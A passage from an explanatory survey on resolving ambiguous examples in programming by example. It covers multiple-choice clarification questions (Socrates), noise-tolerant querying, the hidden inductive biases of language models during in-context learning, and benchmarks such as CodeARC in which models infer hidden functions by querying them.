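| Parts of the code only | 50–61 | 8–15 | 18 of 24 |
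| Both | 54–96 | 7.5–8 | 24 of 29 |

Marking code was quicker than thinking of an example, but it took more rounds, and the total time did not differ significantly. Developers who could only mark code also accepted wrong programs more often, though the numbers are small. Peleg and colleagues think this is because these developers saw each candidate program run only on the initial example. They recommend offering both kinds of feedback.

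### Socrates: multiple-choice questions about behaviour

Typing the right output for a spreadsheet cell is easy, but producing the right output for a large table or a photo of a crowd takes time and invites mistakes. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces Socrates, which describes a situation and has the user choose what the program should do in it.

Suppose Alice wants to blur every face in her photo collection except her own. She edits one photo to show this, but in that photo she is also the only person smiling, the only blonde and the person furthest to the left. Socrates asks her to imagine another photo with three people in it:

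- Alice is blonde and smiling, and is not the leftmost person.
- Person X is smiling but not blonde, and is the leftmost person.
- Person Y is blonde but not smiling, and is not the leftmost person.

It then asks who should stay unblurred. Four of the programs that fit Alice's first photo each lead to a different answer.

| Program | Unblurred faces | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everyone except Alice | Alice | Only Alice |
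| Blur everyone who isn't smiling | Alice and X | Alice and Person X |
| Blur everyone who isn't blonde | Alice and Y | Alice and Person Y |
| Blur everyone except the leftmost person | X | None of the above |

The description of the photo is a precondition φ, which covers every photo that matches it. Each answer is a postcondition ψᵢ, a statement about the output. If Alice chooses answer i, Socrates keeps the programs P for which the Hoare triple {φ} P {ψᵢ} holds, meaning that whenever the input satisfies φ, the output of P satisfies ψᵢ. A question is valid only if every remaining program falls under exactly one answer.

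Let H be the set of remaining programs and Hᵢ the programs that answer i would keep. The share of programs that a question Q is sure to eliminate, whatever the user answers, is

DP(Q) = 1 − max over answers i of |Hᵢ| / |H|.

Socrates searches for the question that maximizes DP(Q) − λ × C(Q), where C(Q) measures the question's complexity, for instance by its number of conditions, and λ is the penalty per condition. With only the four programs in the table, Alice's question has a DP of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Without Person Y, the question would be shorter, but the "Alice" and "blonde" programs would both leave only Alice unblurred, so DP would fall to 0.50. If describing Person Y takes four extra conditions and λ is 0.05, those conditions lower the score by 0.20 but raise DP by 0.25, so the longer question scores higher. If λ is 0.10, the penalty is 0.40 and the shorter question scores higher.

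DP is close to SampleSy's minimax criterion, except that DP counts every program equally. It therefore gives "blur everyone except Alice" no more weight than "blur everyone who isn't blonde", although far more people would want the first.

Searching for the best combination of description and answers would take too long, so Socrates first chooses a description that separates many pairs of programs. It then groups the programs by what they would do in the situation it describes, merges the groups into three or four answers of similar size, and finds a short condition that distinguishes each answer from the others. When the researchers used an arbitrary description that separated just one pair of programs, the number of questions doubled, and when they grouped the programs at random, it rose by 84%.

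The same method works for tables. In one example, three programs all add up two columns, but one first removes rows with a negative number in the first column and another removes rows with a zero there. Socrates describes a two-row table with −1 in one row and 0 in the other, and asks whether the result should have both rows, only the row with 0, or only the row with −1. The user doesn't have to work out any sums, because all three programs compute them the same way.

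### Results with a perfect oracle

Barnaby and colleagues first tested Socrates with an oracle that always gave the right answer. The 157 tasks were 80 on tables, 15 on JSON (a format for nested data), 37 on image editing and 25 on image search. Each task began with two examples, and they repeated every experiment five times. On the image tasks, they compared Socrates with SmartLabel, a method from *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) that allows for mistakes by the neural networks that recognize objects.

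| Tasks | Socrates | SampleSy | LearnSy | SmartLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables and JSON | 100% | 77.5% | 76.2% | – |
| Image editing and search | 100% | – | – | 85.5% |

The older methods failed mainly because they stop once the remaining programs give the same outputs on a fixed set of inputs, then return one of those programs at random. The researchers counted a task as solved only if the returned program behaved like the intended one on every possible input, which SampleSy does not guarantee.

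The test was also easier than ordinary use in one respect, because the intended program was always among the candidates. A system working from a real user's examples may never generate that program. The average table task had about 50 candidates and the average image-editing task about 1,100, compared with roughly 10²⁵ for a typical text task in the SampleSy study.

### Results with 18 students

The second evaluation measured how often 18 computer science students with programming experience answered the questions correctly. Each student worked on three of the four kinds of task, once with Socrates and once with a method that asked for the output on a particular input (SampleSy for tables and JSON, SmartLabel for images). They read a description of each task and saw an example before answering.

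The students got 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions right and 64.1% of the questions that asked them to label an output. They took an average of 48 seconds per multiple-choice question and 56 seconds per labelled output. The difference in time was statistically significant only for tables, where typing out the result took 99 seconds and choosing an answer took 61. For images, choosing was slightly slower than labelling but much more accurate.

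Many wrong outputs came from slips in work that Socrates does for the user. One student miscounted messages while filling in a summary table. In an image-search task where the right answer was a partly hidden, out-of-focus bicycle in the background, one student selected nothing and another selected the wrong objects. Other mistakes concerned the rule itself. In a JSON task, the intended program gave objects without an "id" the value null, but a student left them out. That student might have wanted them left out in a task of their own, but here the researchers had fixed the right answer in advance.

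Wrong multiple-choice answers are harder to explain because they don't show the person's reasoning. Some may have come from bad translations, since Socrates uses the language model GPT-4o to turn its logical conditions into English and doesn't check the result. Barnaby and colleagues consider this risk negligible because the conditions use a small, fixed vocabulary. The 11.5% error rate already includes any wrong answers caused by mistranslation, but the study can't show how many there were.

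All the students could program, and they worked from a written description of someone else's task. The results therefore don't show how well an office worker would answer questions about the structure of a table, or how people answer when they haven't fully decided what they want.

### How errors add up

Socrates needed between four and six questions for an average task. One wrong answer permanently eliminates the intended program. If answers are independent and each has an 88.5% chance of being right, the chance of four right answers in a row is 0.885⁴, or about 61%. At the 64.1% accuracy for labelled outputs, the chance is 17%.

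The next table shows the same rough calculation for each kind of task, combining the students' accuracy with the average number of questions from the tests that used a perfect oracle.

| Task | Multiple choice | All answers right | Labelled outputs | All answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 4.4 questions, 93.8% accuracy | 75% | 5.1 questions, 86.7% accuracy | 48% |
| JSON | 5.6 questions, 77.8% accuracy | 25% | 2.6 questions, 54.1% accuracy | 20% |
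| Image editing | 4.1 questions, 88.2% accuracy | 60% | 3.7 questions, 57.9% accuracy | 13% |
| Image search | 4.0 questions, 92.3% accuracy | 73% | 4.5 questions, 57.8% accuracy | 8% |

For JSON, Socrates loses most of its advantage because it asks more than twice as many questions. It asks more partly because it distinguishes between programs that SampleSy leaves undecided.

Errors are probably not independent, since some people and some tasks are more prone to them than others. This makes a session without errors more likely than calculated above. In the extreme case, where every session is either entirely right or entirely wrong, 88.5% of sessions would succeed with multiple choice and 64.1% with labelled outputs. The true figures probably lie between these and the earlier 61% and 17%.

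A wrong multiple-choice answer is also harder for the system to detect than a typo such as "Seatle", which can leave no program that fits. Socrates builds every answer from a group of remaining programs, so at least one program remains whatever the user chooses. Even "None of the above" in Alice's question keeps the program that leaves the leftmost person unblurred. A user who makes a mistake, or whose intended program was never a candidate, still gets a program at the end. FlashProg partly protects against this by showing users the extracted table after every answer and letting them undo a step.

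### Methods that tolerate wrong answers

The most direct remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. With 88.5% accuracy and independent errors, at least two out of three answers will be right 96% of the time, which raises the chance of getting four questions right from 61% to 86%. But the user has to answer 12 questions instead of four. Errors are also unlikely to be independent when the question is the same, since the student who left out objects without an "id" would probably do so again.

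Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analyses this approach for yes-or-no questions and proposes a better one that never eliminates a program completely. After each answer, the system multiplies the weight of every program consistent with the answer by 1 − β and the weight of every other program by β, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The constant β must be larger than the user's error rate but smaller than one half.

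Suppose two programs start with equal weights and β is 0.2. A wrong answer reduces the intended program's weight from 0.5 to 0.2. Right answers to the next two questions that separate the programs raise it to 0.5 and then 0.8.

Tolerating wrong answers takes more questions. A yes-or-no answer with an 11.5% error rate carries at most about 0.49 bits of information instead of 1, so even an ideal strategy would need roughly 12 questions to find one program among 50, compared with six if every answer were right. Nowak proves that, under certain conditions, the number of questions still grows only with the logarithm of the number of programs, but the bound is loose for short sessions. At the same error rate, it requires about 76 questions to find one program among 50 with 95% confidence.

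Nowak also covers the case where the right program isn't among the candidates. The system uses a third of its questions on the search and a third on random inputs, and picks the best program from each. It uses the last third on inputs where those two programs disagree and keeps the one with fewer errors. On average, the chosen program's error rate exceeds that of the better program by at most √(3/n), where n is the total number of questions. That limit is 10 percentage points with 300 questions but 50 with 12, so the method offers little protection to someone who will answer only a few.

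Socrates could use Nowak's weights instead of deleting candidates, since its candidate lists are short enough to keep in full. The weight update would need to handle questions with three or four answers, and the system would need a new stopping rule. Barnaby and colleagues did not test this version.

Other researchers have studied how to handle examples that already contain errors, without asking further questions. *Inductive Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data* (2020) describes a system that looks for the program that best balances simplicity against a "loss", a penalty for failing to match the examples. A loss that counts wrong characters would penalize the comma rule only slightly for the missing letter in "Seatle". If the loss closely matches the kind of error in the data, the system can find the right program from a handful of examples, even when every output contains an error. Handa (2021),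 in *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees*, shows how to design the best loss for a known source of errors and gives conditions under which more examples make the right program more likely. This approach may suit typing errors well, but a user who misunderstands the question will make the same mistake consistently, and another program may fit those answers perfectly.

Users may also be unable to answer. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) describes a language-model agent that plans its questions by following a generated program. The agent had no way to recover when a user gave an unexpected reply such as "I don't know". A system that keeps weights can handle that reply by leaving them unchanged and asking about something else.

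## Ambiguous examples in a language model's prompt

The systems described so far store their candidate programs in a form that they can search, count or show to the user. A language model can do the same job without storing candidate programs. Someone writes a few example inputs and outputs in a prompt and adds a new input, and the model continues the text with an output. This is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. If several rules fit the examples, the model still gives one answer, and nobody has a list of the other rules it could have followed.

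The model's preferences among those rules act as a ranking function, as in Flash Fill, but they come from training and aren't written down anywhere. Flash Fill's developers could inspect and change a score, whereas a user can influence a language model's ranking only through the prompt.

### Measuring a hidden preference

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, describe a simple way to find out which of two rules a model prefers. They choose rules h₁ and h₂ and show the model only examples on which the two agree. Then they test it on distinguishing inputs, where the rules give different labels, and calculate

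h-accuracy = share of test inputs on which the model's answer equals h(x).

In one prompt, every review labelled 1 is a positive review of a movie and every review labelled 0 is a negative review of a restaurant, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. A positive restaurant review distinguishes the two rules, because it is labelled 1 under the sentiment rule and 0 under the topic rule. On reviews where the rules disagree, the accuracies for h₁ and h₂ add up to 1 because there are only two possible labels.

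A score far from 50% shows a clear preference for one rule, but a score near 50% is harder to interpret because the model may be switching between the two rules, following a third rule or guessing.

### AmbiBench: people and models on the same prompts

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces AmbiBench, a set of six tasks for comparing models with people. Each task labels a sentence X or Y according to one feature, such as whether it mentions an animal. The features come in pairs. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, and either could explain its label.

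In one experiment, the prompt had two labelled sentences and an instruction that either named or omitted the feature that determined the labels. Each model answered 720 prompts for each kind of instruction. When the instruction omitted the feature, people and many models scored about 50%, as expected, but people picked out negation ("may not be in the film studio") every time. When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both very large and trained on human feedback, came close. Smaller models with that training did poorly, and so did large models without it.

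The other experiment gave up to 20 examples, one after another, with no useful instruction. Tamkin and colleagues compared the results with an ideal learner, which they call a Bayesian oracle. It guesses until the examples single out one feature and is always right from then on. If the two features vary independently, the chance that both still fit after k examples is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which is one half after two examples and about 6% after five. Every model fell well short of the ideal learner. The best model, text-davinci-002, was significantly more accurate than the human participants, but the researchers warn against calling its performance superhuman because the participants may have got tired or distracted over 20 sentences.

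Tamkin and colleagues suspected that human feedback had helped because some of the training prompts combined vague instructions with examples. To test this, they fine-tuned the plain davinci model on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks. The model then did as well as text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement, so the gain apparently came from training on prompts that required working out which of two features mattered.

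### What GPT-3 preferred, and how to change it

Si and colleagues tested davinci and text-davinci-002 with 16 examples per prompt and 1,200 test inputs. Both models relied on sentiment far more than on surface features such as a review's length, its final punctuation mark or the word "food". On tasks with pairs of texts, davinci tended to use shallow features, such as whether the same words appeared in both texts, while text-davinci-002 used the meaning. Neither model had a clear bias toward either a comment's toxicity or an alternative feature such as the religion it mentioned.

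The researchers then tried to steer the models toward the feature that wasn't the dataset's usual label. The table gives the average accuracy on that feature, with the change from the original prompt in brackets.

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Instruction naming the feature | 44.5% (−2.4) | 54.7% (+24.2) |
| Meaningful label words, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% (+15.6) | 54.9% (+24.4) |
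| Explanation after each example | 61.2% (+14.3) | 64.3% (+33.8) |
| Eight examples that separate the rules | 65.5% (+18.6) | 51.6% (+21.1) |

The last row is the most surprising from a version-space view, in which a single example that separates two rules should eliminate one of them. text-davinci-002 had eight such examples and still followed the intended rule only about half the time. Allowing for label errors doesn't explain this, because a learner that started neutral and expected one label in ten to be wrong would favour the intended rule by about 43 million to 1 (9⁸ to 1) after eight such examples. The model seems to have used the examples partly to recognize a familiar task instead of checking each rule against them.

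The averages also hide large differences between features. These are the results for text-davinci-002 on MultiNLI, a dataset where the usual task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Intended feature | No change | Instruction | Label words | Explanation | Separating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7% | 70.7% | 95.5% | 76.4% | 66.0% |
| Which sentence is longer | 27.3% | 34.1% | 22.8% | 53.8% | 40.1% |
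| Whether the words overlap | 39.2% | 35.4% | 36.0% | 42.3% | 51.9% |

Changing the label words almost completely solved the problem for genre and made it slightly worse for length. This matters for spreadsheet tasks, which often depend on length, position and punctuation.

Label words can also conflict with the examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave small models movie reviews with the labels swapped, so that "positive" marked the negative ones. The models followed the swapped labels on about 52% of test reviews, no better than chance. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this rate would be zero for any model because it counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible with only two labels.

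### Do newer models prefer simple rules?

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) used the same kind of test to see whether language models prefer simpler rules. The examples in the prompt fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits". Off-the-shelf models consistently copied the first bit.

Finding a simple explanation is harder when the model has to construct it. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave seven models, including o3 and GPT-5.4, incomplete descriptions of invented worlds and asked for hypotheses that would explain some observations. They scored each set of hypotheses by how much work it did:

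quality = (average number of times the model's hypotheses are used) / (average for the simplest set),

or 0 if the hypotheses left something unexplained. In their illustration, the simplest set is "Fae is a tiger", "all mammals are hairy" and "all rodents are mammals". Explaining the observations uses each of them three times. A model that replaces the rodent rule with separate rules for rats and squirrels, and adds an unnecessary one about cats, has five hypotheses with ten uses between them. Its average is 2 instead of 3, so its quality is 0.67.

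In the smallest worlds, models often explained every observation, but they found the simplest explanation less often. The gap persisted in o3 and GPT-5.4, although both did better than the older Llama3-70B. Common mistakes included repeating an observation as if it were a hypothesis and missing a general category that would have replaced several narrow rules. A model can therefore favour a simple rule that is easy to spot and still miss one that takes several steps to find.

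A simple rule can also be the wrong one. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined the rules that o3 gave for puzzles made of coloured grids. In one puzzle, a grey shape serves as a template for the output. o3 missed the template's role and proposed deleting the most common colour, which happened to be grey in every example. This rule is short and consistent with the examples, like "take the third alphabetic token" for the address column, but it fails when another colour is more common.

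### Copying the nearest example

A model can also reproduce every example in its prompt by reusing the answer to the most similar one. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which copying and following the rule give different answers. In one prompt, "big" adds the ending -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt includes an example in which "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um", and the model must then convert "big many wug". The rule gives "wug-or-nak", but copying the endings from the most similar example gives "wug-or-um".

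Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the rule, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rule. When the researchers blocked the models' access to parts of the prompt, the copying models were affected most by losing the nearby example's ending, and the others by losing the requested word, here "many".

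The preference changed during OLMo-2-7B's training. The requested word began to affect the answer more than the nearby ending after between 336 and 630 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model's accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model needed about 3.6 trillion to write the right form without a list of choices. In experiments on smaller models, more definitions didn't end the copying, but training on documents containing definitions of endings followed by requests for new combinations did.

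### Asking the model for its rule

The obvious way to inspect a hidden ranking is to ask the model which rule it is using. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested this with 100 or 200 labelled examples per prompt, chosen so that only one rule in the hypothesis space fitted them. Each rule involved a few attributes that could be low, medium or high. A rule might require one attribute to be high and another to be low or medium.

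Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters often predicted new labels accurately but stated the wrong rule. They tended to include irrelevant attributes and to accept too many values for the relevant ones. Telling them both the relevant attributes and the right values helped a lot, but adding one plausible wrong value undid much of the benefit. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help, but training the models on both predicting labels and stating rules did. A model's stated rule is therefore weak evidence of how it will label the next row, and it is safer to test the model on inputs that the candidate rules would label differently.

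The choice of examples still matters a great deal. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared examples that fitted several plausible rules with examples that pointed to only one, using two Qwen models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. The models did better when the examples pointed to one rule, and the difference generally grew as the prompt got longer.

### Is the hidden ranking a prior?

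One influential account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference that happens inside the model. Pretraining supplies a prior over tasks, and the examples update it. The model doesn't have to settle on one rule, because it can average over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(f | D) × p(y | x, f),

where the sum runs over the rules f. In the address example with invented priors, a Bayesian predictor that had seen only the Cambridge row would give "Los Angeles" a probability of 0.67 on the next row, from the two comma rules together, and "Los" 0.33.

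The best evidence for this account comes from small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tasks such as estimating the mix of balls in an urn. Some models behaved as if the urn had to be one of those seen in training, and others as if any mix were possible. Greater variety in training favoured the general strategy, while longer training could bring back the memorized one. The researchers predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly by weighting each strategy by its complexity and its fit to the training data. This would also explain a preference for simple rules, though it is not yet clear how well the result carries over to large language models.

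The evidence that general-purpose models follow Bayes' rule is mixed. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the examples makes no difference, because their contributions are multiplied together. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) lists earlier studies in which models weighted evidence differently depending on its position, and came close to Bayesian behaviour only on average over many orderings. A user can check for this by shuffling the examples and seeing whether the answer changes.

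Filbry and colleagues asked models to state probabilities as evidence came in, for instance when identifying invented proteins from measurements. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, recent models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler cases, and when they could run code, they closely approximated them in harder cases. But a model that can calculate with Bayes' rule does not necessarily apply it in every prediction, so someone who pastes in three rows and gets an immediate answer may not benefit from that ability.

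Measuring the prior is also difficult. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave models points from random curves and asked for the next value. The predictions fitted a prior favoring jagged curves better than one favoring smooth curves. However, the same analysis also indicated a jagged prior for a statistical predictor that the researchers had built to favor smooth curves. After they corrected for this, the language models' measured bias toward jagged curves shrank. Further training shifted the models' predictions toward smoother curves, so their prior isn't fixed.

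### When the instruction and the examples disagree

An instruction tells the model something about the task before it considers the examples, so it can also act as a prior. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measure its value by the number of examples it can replace. In their tests, a model saw numbers scattered around a hidden mean with a standard deviation of 60 and had to predict the next one. The prompt might add that the mean came from a normal distribution centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 10. That description is as precise as (60/10)² = 36 examples. With n examples averaging ȳ, the best prediction is

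(36 × 510 + n × ȳ) / (36 + n),

so four examples averaging 560 should move the prediction only from 510 to 515.

Without reasoning, all six models got less than a third of the possible benefit from such a precise description. With reasoning, four of them, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted almost as well as the ideal calculation.

The researchers then made one in ten descriptions wrong and told the models about this error rate. An ideal predictor can detect a wrong description by comparing it with the examples. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 again matched the ideal predictor, and Claude Haiku 5.5 got about two thirds of the benefit. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 relied on the description almost as if the examples couldn't contradict it.

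Without examples, even a small chance that an instruction is wrong greatly reduces its value. Suppose the task is to learn a weighted sum of d inputs, and the instruction is right with probability p. However precise the instruction is, at least 1 − p² of the original error remains. If little is known beforehand, t examples remove about t/d of the error, so the instruction can replace at most about p²d examples. For five inputs and p = 0.9, that is about four. In a more exact calculation by Nguyen and colleagues, a very precise instruction was worth 106 examples if it was certain to be right, but only 4.7 if it had a 10% chance of being wrong. After 100 examples, enough to reveal a wrong instruction, the uncertain instruction's value rose to 83.5 examples. They therefore recommend giving examples along with any instruction that might be wrong.

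Real prompts rarely state how reliable an instruction is. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks on descriptions that were right 90% of the time. The networks still treated descriptions as about 90% reliable when every description in the test was right. A language model may similarly give an instruction the weight it learned in training, regardless of how reliable that instruction is.

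An example can sometimes override an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse". On average, this raised the probability of the substitute word ("letter" in this case) from 0% to 59% in sentences like "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". Adding one ordinary sentence, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", made "mouse" the more likely answer again, though the sentence had little effect without the instruction. The study tested only this model, answering without reasoning. Goworek and Dubossarsky also cite Camassa and Shiller (2026), who found that repeated examples can make models abandon an explicit instruction.

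Examples can also contradict each other. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) gave models four solved arithmetic problems with an unknown operation. For instance, three used addition and one used multiplication. Measurements of the models' internal activity showed traces of both rules. A language model can still answer when examples conflict, which is useful if the odd example is a typo like "Seatle", but the user doesn't get the warning that an empty version space would give.

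## CodeARC: language models that infer a program by querying it

When a system asks a language model for code instead of an answer, the other rules that fit the examples become visible again. The system can sample many programs, run them on the examples, discard those that fail, and look for inputs on which the rest disagree. The language model replaces both the DSL and the ranking function, because it determines which programs the system considers and how plausible each one is.

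### Writing code from examples alone

Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, tried the simplest version of this. Their system sampled Python programs, kept those that reproduced every example, and returned one of them at random. Off-the-shelf models did poorly, so Li and Ellis fine-tuned a model already trained to write code. To make the training data, they had a language model generate new programs and inputs similar to those in a small set of tasks, then ran the programs to get the outputs. They trained the fine-tuned model to recover each program from its input-output pairs.

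The fine-tuned model with 33 billion parameters solved 82% of text-editing tasks, compared with 33% for Excel's Flash Fill. It generated at least one correct program for 88% of tasks, but in 6% of all tasks the system returned a different program that also fitted the examples. The model almost never succeeded on its first try and needed tens or hundreds of sampled programs, which took a few minutes per task.

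Using Python greatly widened the hypothesis space. The model could number the lines of a poem or turn "NY" into "New York", which needs knowledge that the examples don't contain. But its success depended on the training tasks. A 7-billion-parameter version solved 76% of one set of tasks after training on similar ones, and 59% after training on an easier collection.

Zhang and Park (2025), in *PBE Meets LLM*, found that GPT-4o did well on tables without fine-tuning. They scored each method by the share of cells it got right. GPT-4o averaged 0.797, compared with 0.571 for Foofah, which searches through sequences of table operations, and 0.473 for Microsoft's PROSE. The two older systems did well mainly on the kinds of task they were built for. PROSE scored 0.949 on its own benchmark and below 0.3 on each of the other four. A combined method that tried Foofah first and used GPT-4o when Foofah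 failed scored 0.863.

GPT-4o often failed when the example was ambiguous. In one task, each row of the input had an item code, a number and an amount, and the output listed all the amounts in a single row. The numbers in the example were 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the rule could have been either to list the amounts in order or to use each number as a position in the output. GPT-4o's program used the second rule and crashed on the test table, where the numbers were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. On tasks with this kind of ambiguity, 87% of the test cases failed.

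Models have improved a lot since then. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. On ARC-AGI-3, where the model must discover an environment's rules by acting in it, it scored 30.2%, the highest score at the time. *DatalogBench* (2026) tests programs in Datalog, a language for logical queries. Claude Opus 5 got 75.7% right from a written request and one example, while symbolic synthesizers that learned from examples got at most 36.0%. The written request makes that comparison uneven, but adding an example to the request also raised the average score across six models by about six points.

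Long programs are still hard to find. *PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025) asks models for a chain of find-and-replace steps that turns one list of strings into another. The order matters, because replacing "c" with "wa" and then "a" with "e" turns "cab" into "weeb", while the opposite order gives "waeb". On the hardest problems, with chains of up to 20 steps, even GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b solved fewer than 5%. The benchmark accepts any chain that fits the examples, so the models failed because they couldn't find a consistent program, not because the examples were ambiguous.

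### Hidden functions and a budget of queries

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which the model can ask for more examples. It contains 1,114 Python functions of 2 to 74 lines, taken from three collections of programming exercises. Each function is hidden from the model, which sees ten inputs with their outputs and has to write a function that behaves the same way. The model can choose further inputs and see what the hidden function returns, up to 30 examples including the first ten.

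The model can also submit a program for checking, at most twice. A differential testing tool then searches for inputs on which the submission and the hidden function behave differently. If it finds one, the model sees that input and can revise its program. No tool can prove in general that two programs are equivalent, so a program counts as correct if the tool finds no difference.

Wei and colleagues tested 18 models, once with the function's name (such as "is_palindrome") visible and once with it hidden. The table shows six of the models.

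| Model | Solved, name hidden | Solved, name visible | Examples used, name hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 52.7% | 59.5% | 16.0 |
| o1-mini | 47.7% | 53.2% | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% | 49.8% | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.8% | 39.0% | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 37.8% | 25.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.7% | 19.3% | 28.6 |

The models trained to reason step by step solved the most tasks and used the fewest examples. All 18 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and Wei and colleagues' online leaderboard lists no others, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 could do.

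Ten examples often did not determine the function. Across both versions of the benchmark, o3-mini's first program for a task fitted all ten examples in 1,506 cases, but the testing tool found an error in 640 of them, or 42%. Letting the model ask for more examples helped only a little. With its two checks, o3-mini solved 51.3% of tasks without further examples and 56.1% when it could ask for up to 20.

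Some of these errors would not trouble an ordinary user. In one session, the hidden function checked whether all the items in a list were different. The model wrote a program that compared the items in pairs, which fitted every example. The testing tool then found a list with items that Python can't put in a set. The hidden function used a set, so it stopped with an error, but the model's program gave an answer. The model rewrote its program with a set and passed. A person who wanted to find duplicates would probably have preferred the first version, but the benchmark requires a program to match the hidden function's behavior, including accidents of how its author wrote it.

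### What a model gains by choosing its own queries

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, studied why querying helps. GPT-4o had to identify hidden list-processing programs, rules for generating strings, and equations. When it saw only random examples, its performance peaked at about ten examples and did not improve with up to 100. Bayesian algorithms designed for the same tasks kept improving. GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own queries after the first ten examples.

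The researchers then gave another run of GPT-4o the same queries and answers as a finished list, and it did worse than the run that had chosen the queries. The Bayesian algorithms did not consistently benefit from GPT-4o's queries either. Part of the improvement therefore came from forming and testing a hypothesis along the way, not from the information in the answers. People reviewed 20 of the failures on list programs with random examples and found that GPT-4o had made the rule too complicated in 17.

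This suggests having the language model propose programs and using ordinary code to compare them, pick the query and track which ones the answers have ruled out.

### Using the model as a prior

Chan and Cotterell built such a system and tested it on CodeARC with the function names hidden. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes 64 inputs that resemble the starting examples. These are the only inputs the system can ask about.
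2. The model under test writes 64 programs from the starting examples. Its prompt encourages it to consider different rules that fit.
3. The system runs every program on the examples and gives a weight of zero to any that fails. The others get equal weights. A program that the model finds more plausible turns up more often, so it already counts for more.
4. The system puts programs that give the same outputs on all 64 inputs into one group, however different their code is.
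5. If one group has more than half of the total weight, the system returns a program from it. Otherwise, it asks about the input with the highest information gain, removes the programs that gave a different output, and checks again.

Suppose the only example turns the list [3, 1, 2] into 3, and 12 sampled programs fit it. Five return the largest item, four return the first item and three return the length of the list. The table shows three inputs the system could query. The last column gives the information gained from the least helpful answer to each query.

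| Input | Largest (5 programs) | First (4 programs) | Length (3 programs) | Information gain | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 5] | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1.55 bits | 1.26 bits |
| [4, 2] | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.81 bits | 0.42 bits |
| [2, 2] | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

No group has more than half the weight, so the system requests the output for [1, 5]. Each of the three possible answers leaves only one group. If the 64 inputs had included only lists like [4, 2] and [2, 2], "largest" and "first" would have formed one group with nine of the 12 programs, and the system would have stopped without separating them.

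After a few answers, most of the sampled programs may have dropped out. When the remaining weight is worth fewer than four equally weighted programs, the system samples a new set with the answers added to the prompt. The longer prompt changes how often each program turns up, so a plain count would no longer reflect the original prior. The system corrects for this by giving each consistent program f the weight

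w(f) = p⁰(f) / q(f),

where p⁰(f) is the probability of the code under the original prompt and q(f) its probability under the new one. If a program's probability has risen from 2% to 10%, each copy gets a weight of 0.2. Chan and Cotterell leave out the model's reasoning text and the sampling temperature when they calculate these probabilities, so the correction is approximate. In a test on 100 problems, equal weights needed more examples with all six models but made no significant difference to accuracy. The correction also requires the probability of every token, which companies that sell access to closed models may not provide.

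### Eight questions at most

Chan and Cotterell's bound shows how many questions this can take. Suppose the group containing the right program starts with 1/64 of the weight, and every answer provides at least 0.7 bits. The number of questions is then at most

⌊(1/0.7) × log₂(64/2)⌋ + 1 = ⌊5/0.7⌋ + 1 = 8.

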